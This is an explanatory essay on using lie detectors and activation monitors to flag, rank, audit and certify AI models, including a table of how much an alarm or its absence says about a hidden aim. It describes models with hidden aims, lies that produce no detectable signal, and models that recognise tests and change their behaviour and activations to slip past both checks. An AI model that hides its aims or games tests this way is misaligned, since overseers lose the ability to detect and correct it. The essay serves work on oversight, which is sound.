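Flagging needs the least understanding, because an alarm only prompts further action. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. It also warns that researchers still understand little about how well many monitoring techniques work. For flagging, developers can reduce this uncertainty by reviewing samples of answers that did and did not raise an alarm, if reviewers can recognise the problem.

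A detector can rank answers without a threshold for what counts as a lie. If reviewers have time to read only 1,000 transcripts out of a million, the ranking can help them choose which ones. But a detector that ranks answers correctly within one kind of conversation may not do so across several kinds, because honest answers in a tense conversation can score higher than lies in a calm one. Comparing two models is harder still, since their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to honesty.

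In an audit, the auditor can use a detector to get hypotheses and then test them with other evidence. If an activation oracle suggests that a model favours one company, the auditor can ask the model for product recommendations and count how often that company appears. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. A tool that nobody can fully explain can therefore still be useful, as long as its false leads don't take up too much of the auditor's time.

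Certifying is much harder because it relies on the absence of an alarm. Certifying is close to what Cooney and colleagues call the strong hope for lie detectors. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and the detector raises a false alarm for 2% of models without one. The table shows how the probability of a hidden aim changes after the test.

| Share of models with hidden aims that the detector catches | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
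|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 74% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 22% | 9.7% |

An alarm is evidence of a hidden aim in all three cases, and the developer can investigate further. The absence of an alarm is strong evidence against one only if the catch rate is high. If the detector catches 5% of models with hidden aims, the absence of an alarm barely lowers the probability.

If a detector caught all of 100 deceptive models chosen at random from a group, the developer could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 3% of the deceptive models in that group. But this bound doesn't apply to a more capable model outside the group. Asking that model more questions may not help. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each lie, it would almost certainly catch a model that lied ten times, but if the model's lies don't produce the signal the detector relies on, it will miss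 all ten.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence to argue that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their behaviour and alignment. One limitation the report mentions is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

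How much a lie detector could add to this evidence depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the other methods. If behavioural tests and a detector each miss 20% of misaligned models, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same models. They could miss the same models if a model that recognises a test changes both its behaviour and the activations that the detector reads. A partial explanation of the detector's signal could help developers find out whether this happens.
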